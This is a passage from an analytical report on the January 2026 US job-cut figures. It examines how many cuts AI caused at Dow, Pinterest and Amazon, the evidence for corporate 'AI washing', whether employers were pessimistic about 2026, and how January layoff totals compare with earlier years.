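The 4,500 jobs also include some outside the US. They are 13% of Dow's worldwide workforce of 34,600, and the company promised to consult local stakeholders in each region. Challenger counted 4,701 cuts in the whole chemical industry, mostly Dow's, so it probably used the worldwide figure. If so, some of January's AI-attributed cuts at "US-based employers" were planned for other countries.

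### Pinterest

Pinterest tied its cuts to AI more explicitly than Amazon or Dow. In a regulatory filing on 27 January, it said it would cut "less than 15%" of its staff. Singh (2026) calculated in *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to redirect resources to AI* that this meant fewer than 780 jobs, based on the 5,205 employees Pinterest had the previous September. The Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut 'Less Than 15%' of Staff Amid AI Push* reported that the company planned to finish by the end of September 2026 and expected charges of $35 million to $45 million.

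Pinterest said in the filing that it was cutting jobs to move resources to "AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution". In a separate statement, it said its strategy included "hiring AI-proficient talent". It did not suggest in either passage that AI had taken over the work of the people who were leaving. Pinterest wanted to spend money on different employees and on AI products, which is a modest form of the funding claim. If it hired as planned, its workforce would shrink by less than the number of layoffs.

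Such a statement can be tested by looking at whom the company dismisses and whom it hires. Expedia, the travel website, had a similar message about AI that week, but the Daily Herald reported that the 162 technology workers it cut in Seattle included machine-learning scientists. Expedia may still have been sincere, since a company can drop one AI project for another, but its cuts show that "moving resources to AI" is too vague to take on trust.

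Pinterest also had a business problem, because it competes for advertising with TikTok and with Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Investors did not welcome the plan, and the shares closed down 9.6% that day, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Pinterest may still have mentioned AI to please investors.

### How large could AI's share be?

Challenger probably put all 4,500 of Dow's cuts under Artificial Intelligence, though this is an inference. If so, they make up 59% of the category. Pinterest's cuts would add at most another 10%, leaving about 2,300 cuts at employers that the report doesn't name.

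Goldman Sachs' economists reported in their AI tracker on 16 January that layoffs attributed to AI had affected "very few employees" since December. That was no longer true by the end of the month, because one chemical company had attributed many job cuts to AI.

AI's share of the January total therefore depends most on how Dow and Amazon are classified. The table is based on the assumption that Dow's 4,500 cuts and 780 at Pinterest are classified under AI and Amazon's 16,000 under Restructuring.

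| Assumption | AI cuts | Share of all cuts |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI category without Dow and Pinterest | 2,344 | 2.2% |
| AI category without Dow | 3,124 | 2.9% |
| AI category as published | 7,624 | 7.0% |
| AI category plus a tenth of Amazon's cuts | 9,224 | 8.5% |
| AI category plus all of Amazon's cuts | 23,624 | 21.8% |
| AI category plus all Restructuring | 27,668 | 25.5% |

The last row adds every Restructuring cut to the published AI count, which gives (7,624 + 20,044) / 108,435, or about 26%. This figure assumes that AI caused all of Amazon's cuts, which the company explicitly denied, and every other restructuring that employers announced that month. Even then, almost three quarters of the cuts would have had other causes.

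The true share could be higher than that, because a company that cuts payroll to pay for data centers could call it cost-cutting. Adding the whole Cost-Cutting category would raise the share to 29%. There is no comparable way to set a lower limit. If "because of AI" means only that AI was already doing the work, the share could be close to zero, because neither Dow nor Pinterest identified any job that AI had taken over.

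The plausible range is narrower than the one in the table. Few of the 7,624 cuts look like AI replacing workers, so AI's share was probably well below 7% if only replacement counts. If cuts made to fund AI or in anticipation of it also count, some of Amazon's may well qualify, and a share somewhat above 7% is quite possible.

### The evidence for AI washing

Forrester found in January that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature applications ready, and Futurism used this finding against the AI explanation. The finding rests on conversations with clients. J. P. Gownder, a Forrester analyst, wrote that clients tell the firm that a fifth of their staff are losing their jobs to AI, and ask for advice. TechFinitive's *Is AI coming for your job?* quotes him as writing that when Forrester asks whether they have an application ready, "nine out of ten times the answer is no". CXM's *Forrester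 Predicts AI Will Cut 10.4 Million US Jobs by 2030* also attributes the finding to talks with clients, some of whom admitted that they were not even developing an application.

Forrester's analysts speak to many companies, and such an admission is some evidence because it is embarrassing to make. But the nine-in-ten figure is not a count, and it is likely to be too high for employers in general, because companies that ask a consultant how to manage AI layoffs are probably less prepared than those that don't need to ask.

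Gownder also concluded that most of the layoffs were financially driven, with AI as "just the scapegoat, at least today". That goes further than the evidence. An employer without a working AI application can't have replaced workers with it, but may expect to have one soon, or may be cutting staff to pay for it. Forrester defines AI washing as attributing financially motivated cuts to "future AI implementation", which covers both pretexts and sincere but premature bets. Forrester also predicted that companies would quietly reverse over half of AI-attributed layoffs as they discovered how hard it is to replace people too early. This suggests that many of the bets are sincere, since an employer that used AI only as an excuse would not have been counting on it to replace people.

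The consultancy Oxford Economics came to a similar view from national statistics. In a January report quoted in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), its economists argued that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring. But they wrote only that they suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story".

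Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) argues mainly that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the remaining workers should produce more per person, and productivity growth should be accelerating. "Generally, it isn't," according to the paper's summary. This is a sensible test of whether AI was replacing workers across the economy, but it reveals little about particular companies. By Oxford's own figures, employers attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, while 1.5 million to 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in a typical month. Even if AI had replaced all 55,000 workers, national productivity would hardly have moved. The test also has no bearing on cuts that employers made to fund AI or in the hope of using it later.

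A Resume.org poll of 1,000 hiring managers gives more direct evidence that managers adjust their explanations to suit their audience. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reported that 59% admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints. AI may still have been a real reason for those decisions, and few hiring managers write the announcements that Challenger counts. Still, the poll suggests that the temptation to emphasize AI is common.

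Andy Challenger thought the market appeared to reward such announcements, and Molly Kinder called AI a "very investor-friendly message" in the article that the Oman Observer reprinted. But Pinterest's shares fell sharply, and Dow's were down 5.8% on the morning of its announcement, though Dow's poor forecast could explain its drop.

Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, describes research with similar results from a larger sample of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and in more than half the cases it was negative or negligible. Block, a financial technology company whose shares jumped, was an exception. This weakens the claim that AI washing raises share prices, but not the claim that companies do it, because executives may wrongly expect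 it to work. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School told Lichtenberg that companies used to announce "phantom layoffs" that they never carried out, because share prices rose on the news, until investors caught on.

Ma also found some evidence that companies cut jobs to fund AI investment. Announcements of AI-related job cuts became more frequent as AI investment announcements did, and some companies dismissed people before investing, to free up capital. The two kinds of announcement could have increased together just because it became fashionable to mention AI in both, but the decision by some companies to cut jobs first is harder to explain that way.

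### What executives told surveys

Executives have less reason to impress investors when they answer a survey confidentially than when they make an announcement. The best-timed survey was by economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and at Duke University. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses 748 responses from financial executives, collected between 11 November and the middle of January. That is roughly when, according to Andy Challenger, employers were settling the plans they announced in January.

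The executives reported that AI had a negligible effect on headcount in 2025, and on average they expected an effect close to zero in 2026. But large companies expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.8% in 2026. Executives ranked cutting labor costs below raising productivity as a reason to invest in AI.

Dow planned to cut 13% of its staff, about sixteen times the 0.8% average. It may have been one of a few companies with far more ambitious plans than average. If not, most of its cuts had little to do with AI.

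In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 90% of the firms similarly reported no measurable effect of AI on employment, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. Teams in the four countries asked identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

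Other surveys found much higher figures. In Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies*, 31% of companies said AI had already allowed them to reduce headcount. Tech.co's *Study* reports that the consulting firm Mercer found 99% of chief executives were preparing to cut staff because of AI and automation.

The results probably differ partly because the surveys measured different things. A company that dropped two posts counts as much toward the 31% as one that dropped 2,000, whereas the Fed and Duke economists asked about the size of the effect. "Preparing" to cut staff also commits a chief executive to very little. Mercer's figure is good evidence that anticipation was widespread among executives, but weak evidence of how many jobs companies had cut because of it by January.

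De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026), writing for S&P Global, take a middle position. In their worldwide survey, the share of businesses that had cut staff because of AI over the previous year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. Among large companies the gap was 8 points, and it was expected to widen to 13 over the coming year. In a companion survey, only 24% of organizations named cutting staff as an aim of their AI projects, and only 37% of the past year's projects were live and delivering value. These figures are consistent with real AI layoffs at big companies like Dow and Amazon, but they also mean many employers could not yet have replaced anyone with AI.

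Companies apparently cut jobs whether or not their AI worked. Angelo (2026) reported in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* that 80% of the companies surveyed by the research firm Gartner had reduced their workforces, and that Gartner found no correlation between the reductions and higher returns. If AI replacing workers were the usual reason for the cuts, they should have been concentrated at the companies whose AI worked best.

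### Could the AI count be too low?

Citing AI as the reason for layoffs can hurt a company, although the case for AI washing assumes that it helps. Ma and colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that workers' comments about AI became sharply more negative when companies announced layoffs because of AI. A company that needs its remaining staff to adopt AI tools therefore has good reason to attribute the layoffs to something else.

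In 2024, UPS chief executive Carol Tomé said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history, Fortune reported, but a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Amazon's prediction and later denials look similar, and an outsider can't tell whether Amazon was correcting a misunderstanding or avoiding bad publicity.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing WARN notices, the advance warnings of large layoffs, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the cuts. Employers that tick the box must name the technology, according to the National Law Review. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* found that in nearly a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering about 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason.

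This result is consistent with both theories. Employers may have hidden AI's role from the state, or they may have exaggerated it to investors and been more careful on an official form. The question also covers only work taken over by technology, so a company that dismissed people to pay for data centers could honestly leave the box empty. But the result makes it hard to believe that employers commonly replaced workers with AI and were open about it.

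AI can also reduce employment without layoffs if companies stop filling vacancies. *The Great Turnover* (2026) reports that only 9% of hiring managers in the Resume.org poll said AI had fully replaced certain roles, but 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. In one of the New York Fed's August surveys, very few businesses in New York and northern New Jersey said they had laid anyone off because of AI, but some said they had scaled back hiring because of it. A count of announced job cuts would not include this reduced hiring. AI's effect on employment may therefore have been larger than its 7% share of the announced cuts suggests, but this does not justify attributing more of the 108,435 cuts to it.

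Judgments about what AI could do in early 2026 went out of date quickly. Oxford Economics warned that the productivity picture "could change quickly" if AI kept improving and companies adopted it fast. Forrester had already raised its 2023 forecast of US jobs lost to generative AI by 2030 from 2.4 million to 5.17 million, according to the trade news site Channel Dive. Better tools could later prove an employer right to have cut staff in anticipation of them, but that would not mean AI was already doing the work when the employer announced the cuts.

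## Do the cuts show that employers were pessimistic about 2026?

Andy Challenger argued in only two sentences of the January report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas that employers were pessimistic about 2026. He said that employers usually announce many cuts in the first quarter, but that this total was high for a January. Since companies decide on such cuts weeks before announcing them, he reasoned that they had made most of these plans at the end of 2025, and he took this as a sign that they were not optimistic about the year ahead.

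The total was high, but it counts planned job cuts, not pessimistic employers. One company that plans 30,000 cuts adds as much to the total as a thousand companies that plan 30 each, but the thousand companies would be much better evidence of widespread pessimism. UPS and Amazon made up 42% of the total, and the January report doesn't give the number of companies behind the rest.

Many of the cuts could plausibly have been decided in December 2025, but this is doubtful for the largest ones. UPS had announced in January 2025 the plan behind its cuts, and Amazon's reorganization was under way by October 2025. Both companies may have been pessimistic about 2026, but they had decided to shrink before December.

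Andy Challenger had also read the end of 2025 differently a few weeks earlier. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) reported that December had the fewest cuts of any month in 2025 and the highest hiring plans for a December since 2022. He called this "a positive sign after a year of high job cutting plans", according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *December Layoffs Fell 50%*. He warned that December is usually slow, and he may have changed his mind when the January figures came in. But the announcements companies made in December showed no sign that they were making pessimistic plans.

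Inferring a gloomy outlook from planned cuts is the weakest part of the argument. A company can cut jobs because it has dropped a customer, bought a competitor or automated a warehouse, and still expect a good year. "The outlook for 2026" is also ambiguous. A hospital that expects less money from Medicaid is pessimistic about its own budget but may not expect a weak economy.

### The reasons employers gave

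Two of Challenger's categories directly support the claim that employers were pessimistic about 2026. Employers attributed 28,392 cuts to Market/Economic Conditions and 2,172 to Demand Downturn. These 30,564 cuts were 28% of the total, or 39% of the total excluding UPS.

It isn't clear that this share was unusual. The same two categories made up 22% of all cuts in 2025, or 29% without DOGE Actions. The monthly number also varies a lot. Cuts attributed to Market/Economic Conditions fell to 10,114 in February, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026). Employers' view of the year is unlikely to have improved that much in four weeks, so the category's total probably depends on a few large announcements.

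The label is also broad, since "conditions" can describe the present as easily as the future. But some pessimistic employers probably appear under other headings. Adding Cost-Cutting, Closing, Tariffs and Financial Loss brings the count to 47,482 cuts, still only 44% of the total. Even that figure is generous, because companies also close stores and departments in good years.

Employers cited tariffs for only 294 cuts in January, after 7,908 in all of 2025. Yet Heather Long, the Navy Federal Credit Union economist whom Wallace quoted, blamed tariff and immigration policy for weak hiring. Both can be true because Challenger's table covers only jobs that companies eliminate. If a company doesn't know what its imports will cost next year, leaving vacancies unfilled is cheaper than paying severance and perhaps hiring again if tariffs come down.

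CEOs' answers to surveys fit this account. Axios' *CEOs plan more investment, soft hiring* (2025) reported in September that tariffs and uncertainty had held back hiring plans at large companies, even though 38% of CEOs planned to increase capital spending. In the February 2026 survey for The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence*, 71% of CEOs reported higher costs because of tariffs; 44% had passed these on to customers or intended to, and 27% had absorbed them. A company that absorbed the costs and later cuts staff may well describe the decision as cost-cutting without mentioning tariffs.

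Immigration policy has no category in Challenger's table. It could slow hiring by reducing the number of available workers, but that would give employers a reason to keep their existing staff.

### UPS and its Amazon deliveries

UPS accounts for 28% of the January total and nearly all of the cuts attributed to Contract Loss. On its 27 January earnings call, UPS attributed its cuts to a plan, announced a year earlier, to halve the volume it delivered for Amazon over 18 months. Amazon was its largest customer, but UPS had called the business "extraordinarily dilutive" to its profit margins, according to CP24's *UPS to eliminate 30,000 more jobs as Amazon volume cuts accelerate* (2026), a Reuters report. Challenger's statement that UPS was cutting jobs "after severing ties with Amazon" overstates the change, since about half of the volume would remain.

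UPS needs fewer sorters, drivers and buildings when it handles fewer packages. Its plans for 2026 look much like what it already did in 2025.

| | 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduction in Amazon packages per day | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Labor hours removed | 26.9 million | About 25 million |
| Operational positions eliminated | 48,000, including 15,000 seasonal | Up to 30,000 |
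| Buildings closed | 93 | 24 in the first half, possibly more later |

Excluding seasonal jobs, UPS eliminated 33,000 positions in 2025. The January announcement continued the cuts at about the same pace, for a similar reduction in packages. There is little sign in these numbers that UPS had changed its view of the economy in 2026.

UPS's chief financial officer, Brian Dykes, told Reuters that UPS also planned no layoffs and that many of the cuts would come from not replacing part-time workers who left. He said on the call that the company would eliminate the positions through attrition and expected to offer full-time drivers a second round of buyouts. Bloomberg's *UPS to Cut Another 30,000 Jobs in Sweeping Cost-Savings Push* (2026) reported more cautiously that UPS would "largely" rely on attrition and buyouts. UPS did not estimate how many jobs it would cut by each method, and it had not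 yet offered the buyouts. Its cuts, which made up more than a quarter of those announced in January, may therefore have involved no dismissals.

UPS gave up the work by choice, which is weaker evidence of pessimism about its own sales than losing a contract against its will would be. On the same call, it forecast that revenue would rise from $88.7 billion in 2025 to about $89.7 billion in 2026, while analysts had expected almost $88 billion. The chief executive, Carol Tomé, expected the US small-package market outside Amazon to grow by a low single-digit percentage, and said the strategy was "not a shrink-the-company strategy".

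Soft demand may have contributed to the job cuts at UPS. Its average daily US volume fell 10.8% in the fourth quarter, and it attributed only "more than half" of the decline to Amazon and other low-margin business that it had chosen to drop. Changes in trade policy had also hurt its international profits. Automation may have contributed too, because UPS said that handling a package cost 28% less in its automated buildings than in its conventional ones. But the Amazon plan is enough to explain a cut of this size, so the 30,000 jobs are very weak evidence of pessimism about 2026.

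### Health care

Health care fits the pessimism explanation better. Employers in the industry announced 17,107 cuts, the most since April 2020. Andy Challenger attributed them to inflation, high labor costs and lower payments from Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programs for people with low incomes and for older people.

The employers behind Challenger's health care figure are hard to identify. Becker's ASC Review listed seven hospital systems that cut jobs in January and gave numbers for five of them. The largest was Pomona Valley Hospital Medical Center in California, which planned to eliminate 265 positions because of state and federal funding cuts. The five numbers add up to about 520 cuts, or 3% of Challenger's figure. The category also includes makers of health products, but Challenger doesn't name any of them.

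Much of the gap would disappear if Challenger had mistakenly applied the 10.5% cut in Trinity Health's billing department to the hospital system's whole workforce. Trinity announced the cut in mid-January, and it covered billing staff in 15 states, according to WGVU News' *Trinity Health to lay off over 10% of Revenue Cycle workforce* (2026).

Michigan's layoff notices add to the suspicion. The Upjohn Institute's *Interactive tracking for Michigan layoffs* lists six layoffs between the start of the year and 16 February, covering 507 jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 19,714 cuts in Michigan in January alone. The two counts needn't match, but the gap is very large. Challenger left its January figures for Michigan and health care unchanged in its February report.

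None of this proves that Challenger made the mistake. If it did, and if it put the resulting 14,000 or so cuts under Market/Economic Conditions, correcting the mistake would lower the share of January's cuts that employers attributed to economic conditions or weak demand from 28% to about 18%.

Trinity had reason to worry about 2026, however many people it laid off. It had made a small operating loss on revenue of $25.4 billion in the year to June 2025, and it expected changes in government funding to reduce its annual revenue by as much as $1.5 billion, or 6%. Healthcare Dive also reported that a federal law signed in summer 2025 would take more than $1 trillion out of health spending, and that enhanced insurance subsidies had expired at the end of 2025. Trinity's chief executive, Mike Slubowski, called the changes to Medicare payments "death by 1,000 cuts" in *Why Trinity Health is embracing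 a ‘beginner’s mindset,’ per its CEO*, published by Becker's Hospital Review.

Trinity moved the billing work to an outside vendor, so it continued under another employer. Trinity's managers were clearly pessimistic about the organization's finances. But they would have faced the same funding cuts in a booming economy, and the health care industry as a whole was still hiring in January.

### What executives expected

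Several organizations surveyed executives about the coming months while companies were settling their plans for January. The best-timed survey was by Business Roundtable (2025), an association of chief executives of large US companies, which questioned 164 of them between 21 November and 5 December. The survey's overall index was 80, up four points from the previous quarter but slightly below the long-term average of 83. The association's chair, Chuck Robbins of Cisco, said that CEOs were approaching the first half of 2026 "with some caution".

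The index is the average of three scores, for expected sales, capital spending and employment. Each score is the percentage of CEOs who expect an increase, minus the percentage who expect a decrease, plus 50, so a score of 50 means the two groups are equal. In this survey, sales scored 120, capital spending 79 and employment 41. For the third quarter in a row, more CEOs planned to reduce employment than to increase it, and the average employment score for those quarters was the lowest since the Great Recession.

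The employment score measures plans to cut jobs, so it isn't independent evidence that pessimism caused the cuts. The answers about sales are more useful. According to the detailed results in Business Roundtable's following survey (2026), 35% of CEOs planned in late 2025 to reduce their US employment within six months, but only 5% expected lower sales. Even if all of that 5% planned cuts, the other 30%, or six in seven of the CEOs planning cuts, expected steady or rising sales.

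These are sales in dollars. As Axios' *CEO sentiment improves despite gloomy hiring outlook* (2025) pointed out, the survey doesn't ask CEOs to adjust for higher prices, so some may have expected to sell fewer goods for more money. Still, their sales expectations don't fit well with the idea that companies cut jobs because they expected a bad year.

Other surveys found more pessimism about the economy. The Conference Board, a business research group, measured CEO confidence at 48 in the fourth quarter of 2025, on a scale where readings below 50 are negative. *Economic Optimism Edges Down and Company Outlook Improves* (2025), published on 4 December by the accountants' associations AICPA and CIMA, reported that the share of executives optimistic about the US economy had fallen from 34% to 28% since the previous quarter, while the share optimistic about their own companies had risen from 37%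 to 41%. AICPA and CIMA's *Economic Optimism Rebounds Upward and Company Confidence Strengthens* (2026), published on 5 March, reported that both measures had improved.

| Survey and question | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business Roundtable: overall index | 80 | 89 |
| Business Roundtable: expect higher / lower sales | 74% / 5% | 81% / 5% |
| Business Roundtable: plan more / fewer US employees | 26% / 35% | 32% / 32% |
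| The Conference Board: CEO confidence | 48 | 59 |
| The Conference Board: expect economy to improve / worsen | 24% / 38% | 43% / 13% |
| The Conference Board: plan more / fewer employees | 32% / 29% | 31% / 27% |
| AICPA and CIMA: optimistic about US economy | 28% | 39% |
| AICPA and CIMA: optimistic about own company | 41% | 47% |

Andy Challenger was therefore partly right about the end of 2025. Executives were lukewarm about the economy, though more of them were confident about their own businesses. By the time he published his remark, their mood was already improving. The Conference Board surveyed CEOs from 3 to 16 February, and its measure of CEO confidence rose to its highest level in a year.

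The Conference Board's figures also suggest that planned job cuts don't depend much on the economic outlook. The share of CEOs who expected the economy to worsen fell by 25 percentage points between the two surveys, but the share who planned to reduce their workforce fell by only two points. Staffing plans may change more slowly than opinions, but the share planning cuts would probably have fallen further if a gloomy forecast were the main reason for them.

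According to Axios, CEOs' outlook improved steadily during 2025 after plunging when President Trump began the trade war. If pessimism drove job cuts, employers should have announced the most cuts around the middle of the year, when the outlook was worse. But Challenger counted 47,999 cuts in June and 62,075 in July, far fewer than in January 2026. This is further evidence against the pessimism explanation, though it is weak because monthly totals are erratic.

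The surveys weight every CEO equally, so they can't explain why a particular company cut thousands of jobs. Their results also differ on some points. In a January survey by The Conference Board, 43% of US CEOs ranked uncertainty as the biggest economic threat of 2026, according to the trade site HR Dive. Uncertainty is a good reason to put off hiring, but it isn't the same as pessimism. Small-business owners were gloomier than big-company CEOs in March, CFO Dive reported, but small businesses rarely make the kind of announcement that Challenger counts.

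CEOs became pessimistic later. The Conference Board's measure of CEO confidence fell to 47 in May, according to Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2* (2026). By then the United States was at war with Iran, and nobody planning January's job cuts could have taken that into account.

### Pessimism in a growing economy

Uneven growth could explain why employers might have expected a bad year even though, as Mohamed El-Erian observed, the layoffs came while GDP was growing at about 4%. Axios' *CEO sentiment surges, but executives are split on hiring amid AI boom* (2026) described a possible "jobless boom", in which heavy investment in AI raises national output while the labor market stays weak. Michigan Public reported that many economists expected growth in 2026 to benefit mainly AI-related companies and wealthier Americans.

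A chemical maker or a hospital could therefore expect a poor year while GDP rose. Pessimism could explain cuts in industries that had their own reasons for it, but this doesn't show that employers in general were pessimistic. Even among mid-sized companies, which had faced what the economist Joe Brusuelas called "twin policy shocks" over immigration and trade, 56% expected higher earnings in the first half of 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *RSM US Middle Market Business Index Improves on Rising Revenues and Earnings* (2025).

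Pessimism and AI can also cause job cuts together. Suppose a company wants to spend an extra $30 million a year on AI without reducing its profit. If it expects sales growth to add $30 million in profit, it can pay for the AI and keep all its staff. If it expects flat sales, it has to find the money elsewhere, which means cutting 200 jobs at $150,000 per employee. The company would have kept those jobs if it had expected a better year or had not wanted the AI. Challenger's table would probably list only one of the two reasons.

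Joshua Bolten, who heads Business Roundtable, gave a similar account of the late-2025 survey. He attributed weak hiring plans to an uncertain environment in which AI was driving investment and productivity gains while tariffs raised costs. The survey results are consistent with this, since 39% of CEOs planned to increase capital spending and only 26% planned to add staff. But capital spending includes much besides AI, and the published figures don't show whether the companies that planned to invest were the ones that planned to cut jobs.

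Some evidence also suggests that this is uncommon. Capital spending plans increased most in early 2026, as CEOs became more confident about sales, so large companies seem to invest more when they are optimistic. Amazon was highly profitable and could easily have wanted more data centers and fewer managers without a pessimistic forecast.

Among the companies that announced large cuts in January, Dow is the clearest case of pessimism and AI together, because it forecast weak revenue and hoped to automate work. If Challenger put all of Dow's cuts under Artificial Intelligence, its count of cuts due to economic conditions leaves out one of the month's most pessimistic employers.

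## How much of the total was ordinary for a January?

Employers usually announce more job cuts in January than in December, so part of the total for January 2026 needs no special explanation. UPI (2009) quoted an earlier report in which Challenger called January historically "the heaviest downsizing month". But January totals since 2009 have ranged from 19,064 to 241,749, so the size of the ordinary part depends heavily on the comparison years.

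### Why employers cut jobs in January

Many companies start a new budget in January. The budget sets how many people each department can employ, and managers whose departments have lost positions announce the cuts soon afterward. Announced cuts can include vacant positions, according to CME Group (2024).

January is also when companies learn how the previous year went. UPS and Dow announced their plans for 2026 in the last week of the month, along with their fourth-quarter results. Retailers find out whether their holiday sales were good enough. In January 2017 Macy's said it would close 68 stores and cut 10,000 jobs after failing to benefit from a solid holiday season, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2017 January Job Cut Report* (2017).

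Plans announced in January often cover the whole year, as UPS's did, but Challenger counts all the cuts in January. Some employers may also put off bad news until after the holidays, which would lower December's count and raise January's. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Announced By US-Based Companies Surge 136% to 82,307* (2024), Andy Challenger described "waves of layoff announcements" after a quiet fourth quarter.

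The end of holiday work is a more doubtful reason. Shops, warehouses and delivery companies hire temporary staff in the fall and let them go after the holidays. *January job cuts, led by retail, rise from year-ago low* (Tysiac, 2012) gives this as the reason January is historically the heaviest month in Challenger's count. But Challenger mostly doesn't count these workers, because a company that hired someone until Christmas has no reason to announce in January that the job is over.

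The official figures show how many such jobs Challenger leaves out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which includes seasonal workers, reports 218,000 retail layoffs and discharges in January 2026, before seasonal adjustment. Challenger counted 3,193 announced retail cuts that month, although it had recorded companies' plans to fill 112,873 retail jobs for the 2025 holidays.

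The retail cuts that Challenger does count in January are mostly store closures and layoffs of permanent staff. John Challenger, the firm's chief executive, said in 2017 that a January surge in retail layoffs had become standard, and that retailers were increasingly making these deeper cuts as well as dismissing temporary workers. Macy's did so in 2017 and Walmart in 2016. Retail made up only 3% of the January 2026 total, so post-holiday retail cuts explain very little of it.

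### The January totals

The table lists the January totals for 1995, 2002, 2003 and every year since 2007. The figures for 2002 and 2003 come from PLANSPONSOR's *January Announced Layoffs Skyrocket* (2003), those for 2007 and 2008 from CNNMoney (2008), and those for 2010 and 2011 from Hartford Business Journal's *Jan. U.S. job cuts hit record low* (2011). The rest come from Challenger's releases.

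| Year | January | Previous December | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1995 | 38,962 | – | – |
| 2002 | 248,475 | – | – |
| 2003 | 132,222 | 92,917 | +42% |
| 2007 | 62,975 | – | – |
| 2008 | 74,986 | 44,416 | +69% |
| 2009 | 241,749 | 166,348 | +45% |
| 2010 | 71,482 | – | – |
| 2011 | 38,519 | 32,004 | +20% |
| 2012 | 53,486 | 41,785 | +28% |
| 2013 | 40,430 | 32,556 | +24% |
| 2014 | 45,107 | 30,623 | +47% |
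| 2015 | 53,041 | – | – |
| 2016 | 75,114 | 23,622 | +218% |
| 2017 | 45,934 | 33,627 | +37% |
| 2018 | 44,653 | 32,423 | +38% |
| 2019 | 52,988 | 43,884 | +21% |
| 2020 | 67,735 | 32,843 | +106% |
| 2021 | 79,552 | – | – |
| 2022 | 19,064 | 19,052 | 0% |
| 2023 | 102,943 | 43,651 | +136% |
| 2024 | 82,307 | 34,817 | +136% |
| 2025 | 49,795 | 38,792 | +28% |
| 2026 | 108,435 | 35,553 | +205% |

Cuts rose from December to January in every year for which the table has both figures, though by only 12 jobs in 2022. The 205% increase in 2026 was slightly smaller than the one in 2016, when cuts rose 218% from a December total that was the lowest in 15 years. Employers announced fewer cuts in 2016 as a whole than in 2015.

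January job cuts used to be further above the monthly average than they are now. According to Tysiac, January cuts averaged 101,084 from 1993 to 2011. Without 2010 and 2011, the average was about 106,500, which is almost the same as the total for January 2026 and was 42% more than an average month from 1993 to 2009. From 2010 to 2025, excluding the pandemic year of 2020, January averaged about 57,000, 18% more than an average month. In 2025, only June and December had fewer cuts than January.

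The quarterly figures show a similar, fairly loose pattern. Since 1989 employers have announced an average of 207,756 cuts in the first quarter, 181,307 in the second, 176,025 in the third and 187,106 in the fourth, but the first quarter was the heaviest in only 17 of the 37 years. The pandemic narrows the gap between the averages, because employers announced more than 1.2 million cuts in the second quarter of 2020. Without 2020, the first-quarter average is about 204,000 and the others range from 152,000 to 186,000.

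Economists have usually accounted for the seasonal pattern by comparing each month with the same month a year earlier (Business Record, 2008). This works badly when the earlier month was unusual. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *January 2025 Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Rise 28% to 49,795* (2025), Andy Challenger called January 2025 "relatively quiet" and added that companies had already made major announcements in the first days of February. The 118% increase in January 2026 is relative to that quiet month. The increase was 32% compared with January 2024 and 5% compared with January 2023.

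Employers announced slightly fewer job cuts in January 2023 than in January 2026, but the 2023 total was up 440% from a year earlier because January 2022 had the fewest cuts of any January on record.

### JPMorgan's objection

JPMorgan accepted that the total was the highest for a January since 2009, but thought the comparison "could be misleading on the severity". In a note quoted in *The job market is off to a rocky start this year* (2026), the bank argued that January 2026 was much more similar to recent Januaries than to January 2009.

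JPMorgan was right on the numbers. The January 2026 total was about 133,000 below that of January 2009 and about 42,000 above the January average for 2021 to 2025. The surrounding months differed even more. Employers announced 166,348 cuts in December 2008 and another 337,000 in February and March 2009, so that January was part of a long wave of layoffs. January 2026 was a spike between two fairly quiet months, with 35,553 cuts in December and 48,307 in February.

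The description "highest January since 2009" is also less remarkable than it sounds, because Challenger, Gray & Christmas had used it several times before. It appears in the firm's *2016 January Job Cut Report* (2016) for a total of 75,114, its *January 2021 Job Cuts Report* (2021) for 79,552, and its *Jan ’23 Recession or Correction?* (2023) for 102,943. These totals were poor predictors of what came next. Employers announced fewer cuts in 2021 than in any year since 1990. In early 2023 Andy Challenger said that companies were "preparing for an economic slowdown", much as he did three years later, but no recession followed that year.

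The January 2026 total was still high for a January. It was 62% above the average of the previous five Januaries and higher than each of them. JPMorgan's argument is strongest against the suggestion that the labor market was in the same condition as in 2009.

January 2026 passed January 2023 by only 5,492 cuts, so a small overcount could account for the record. UPS had said it would cut "up to" 30,000 jobs, and Challenger counted all 30,000. If the final number were below about 24,500, the January total would be too small for a record. Challenger may also have wrongly included about 14,000 jobs at Trinity Health, a hospital system. If so, the correct total would be roughly 94,000, below that of January 2023.

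### The largest announcements

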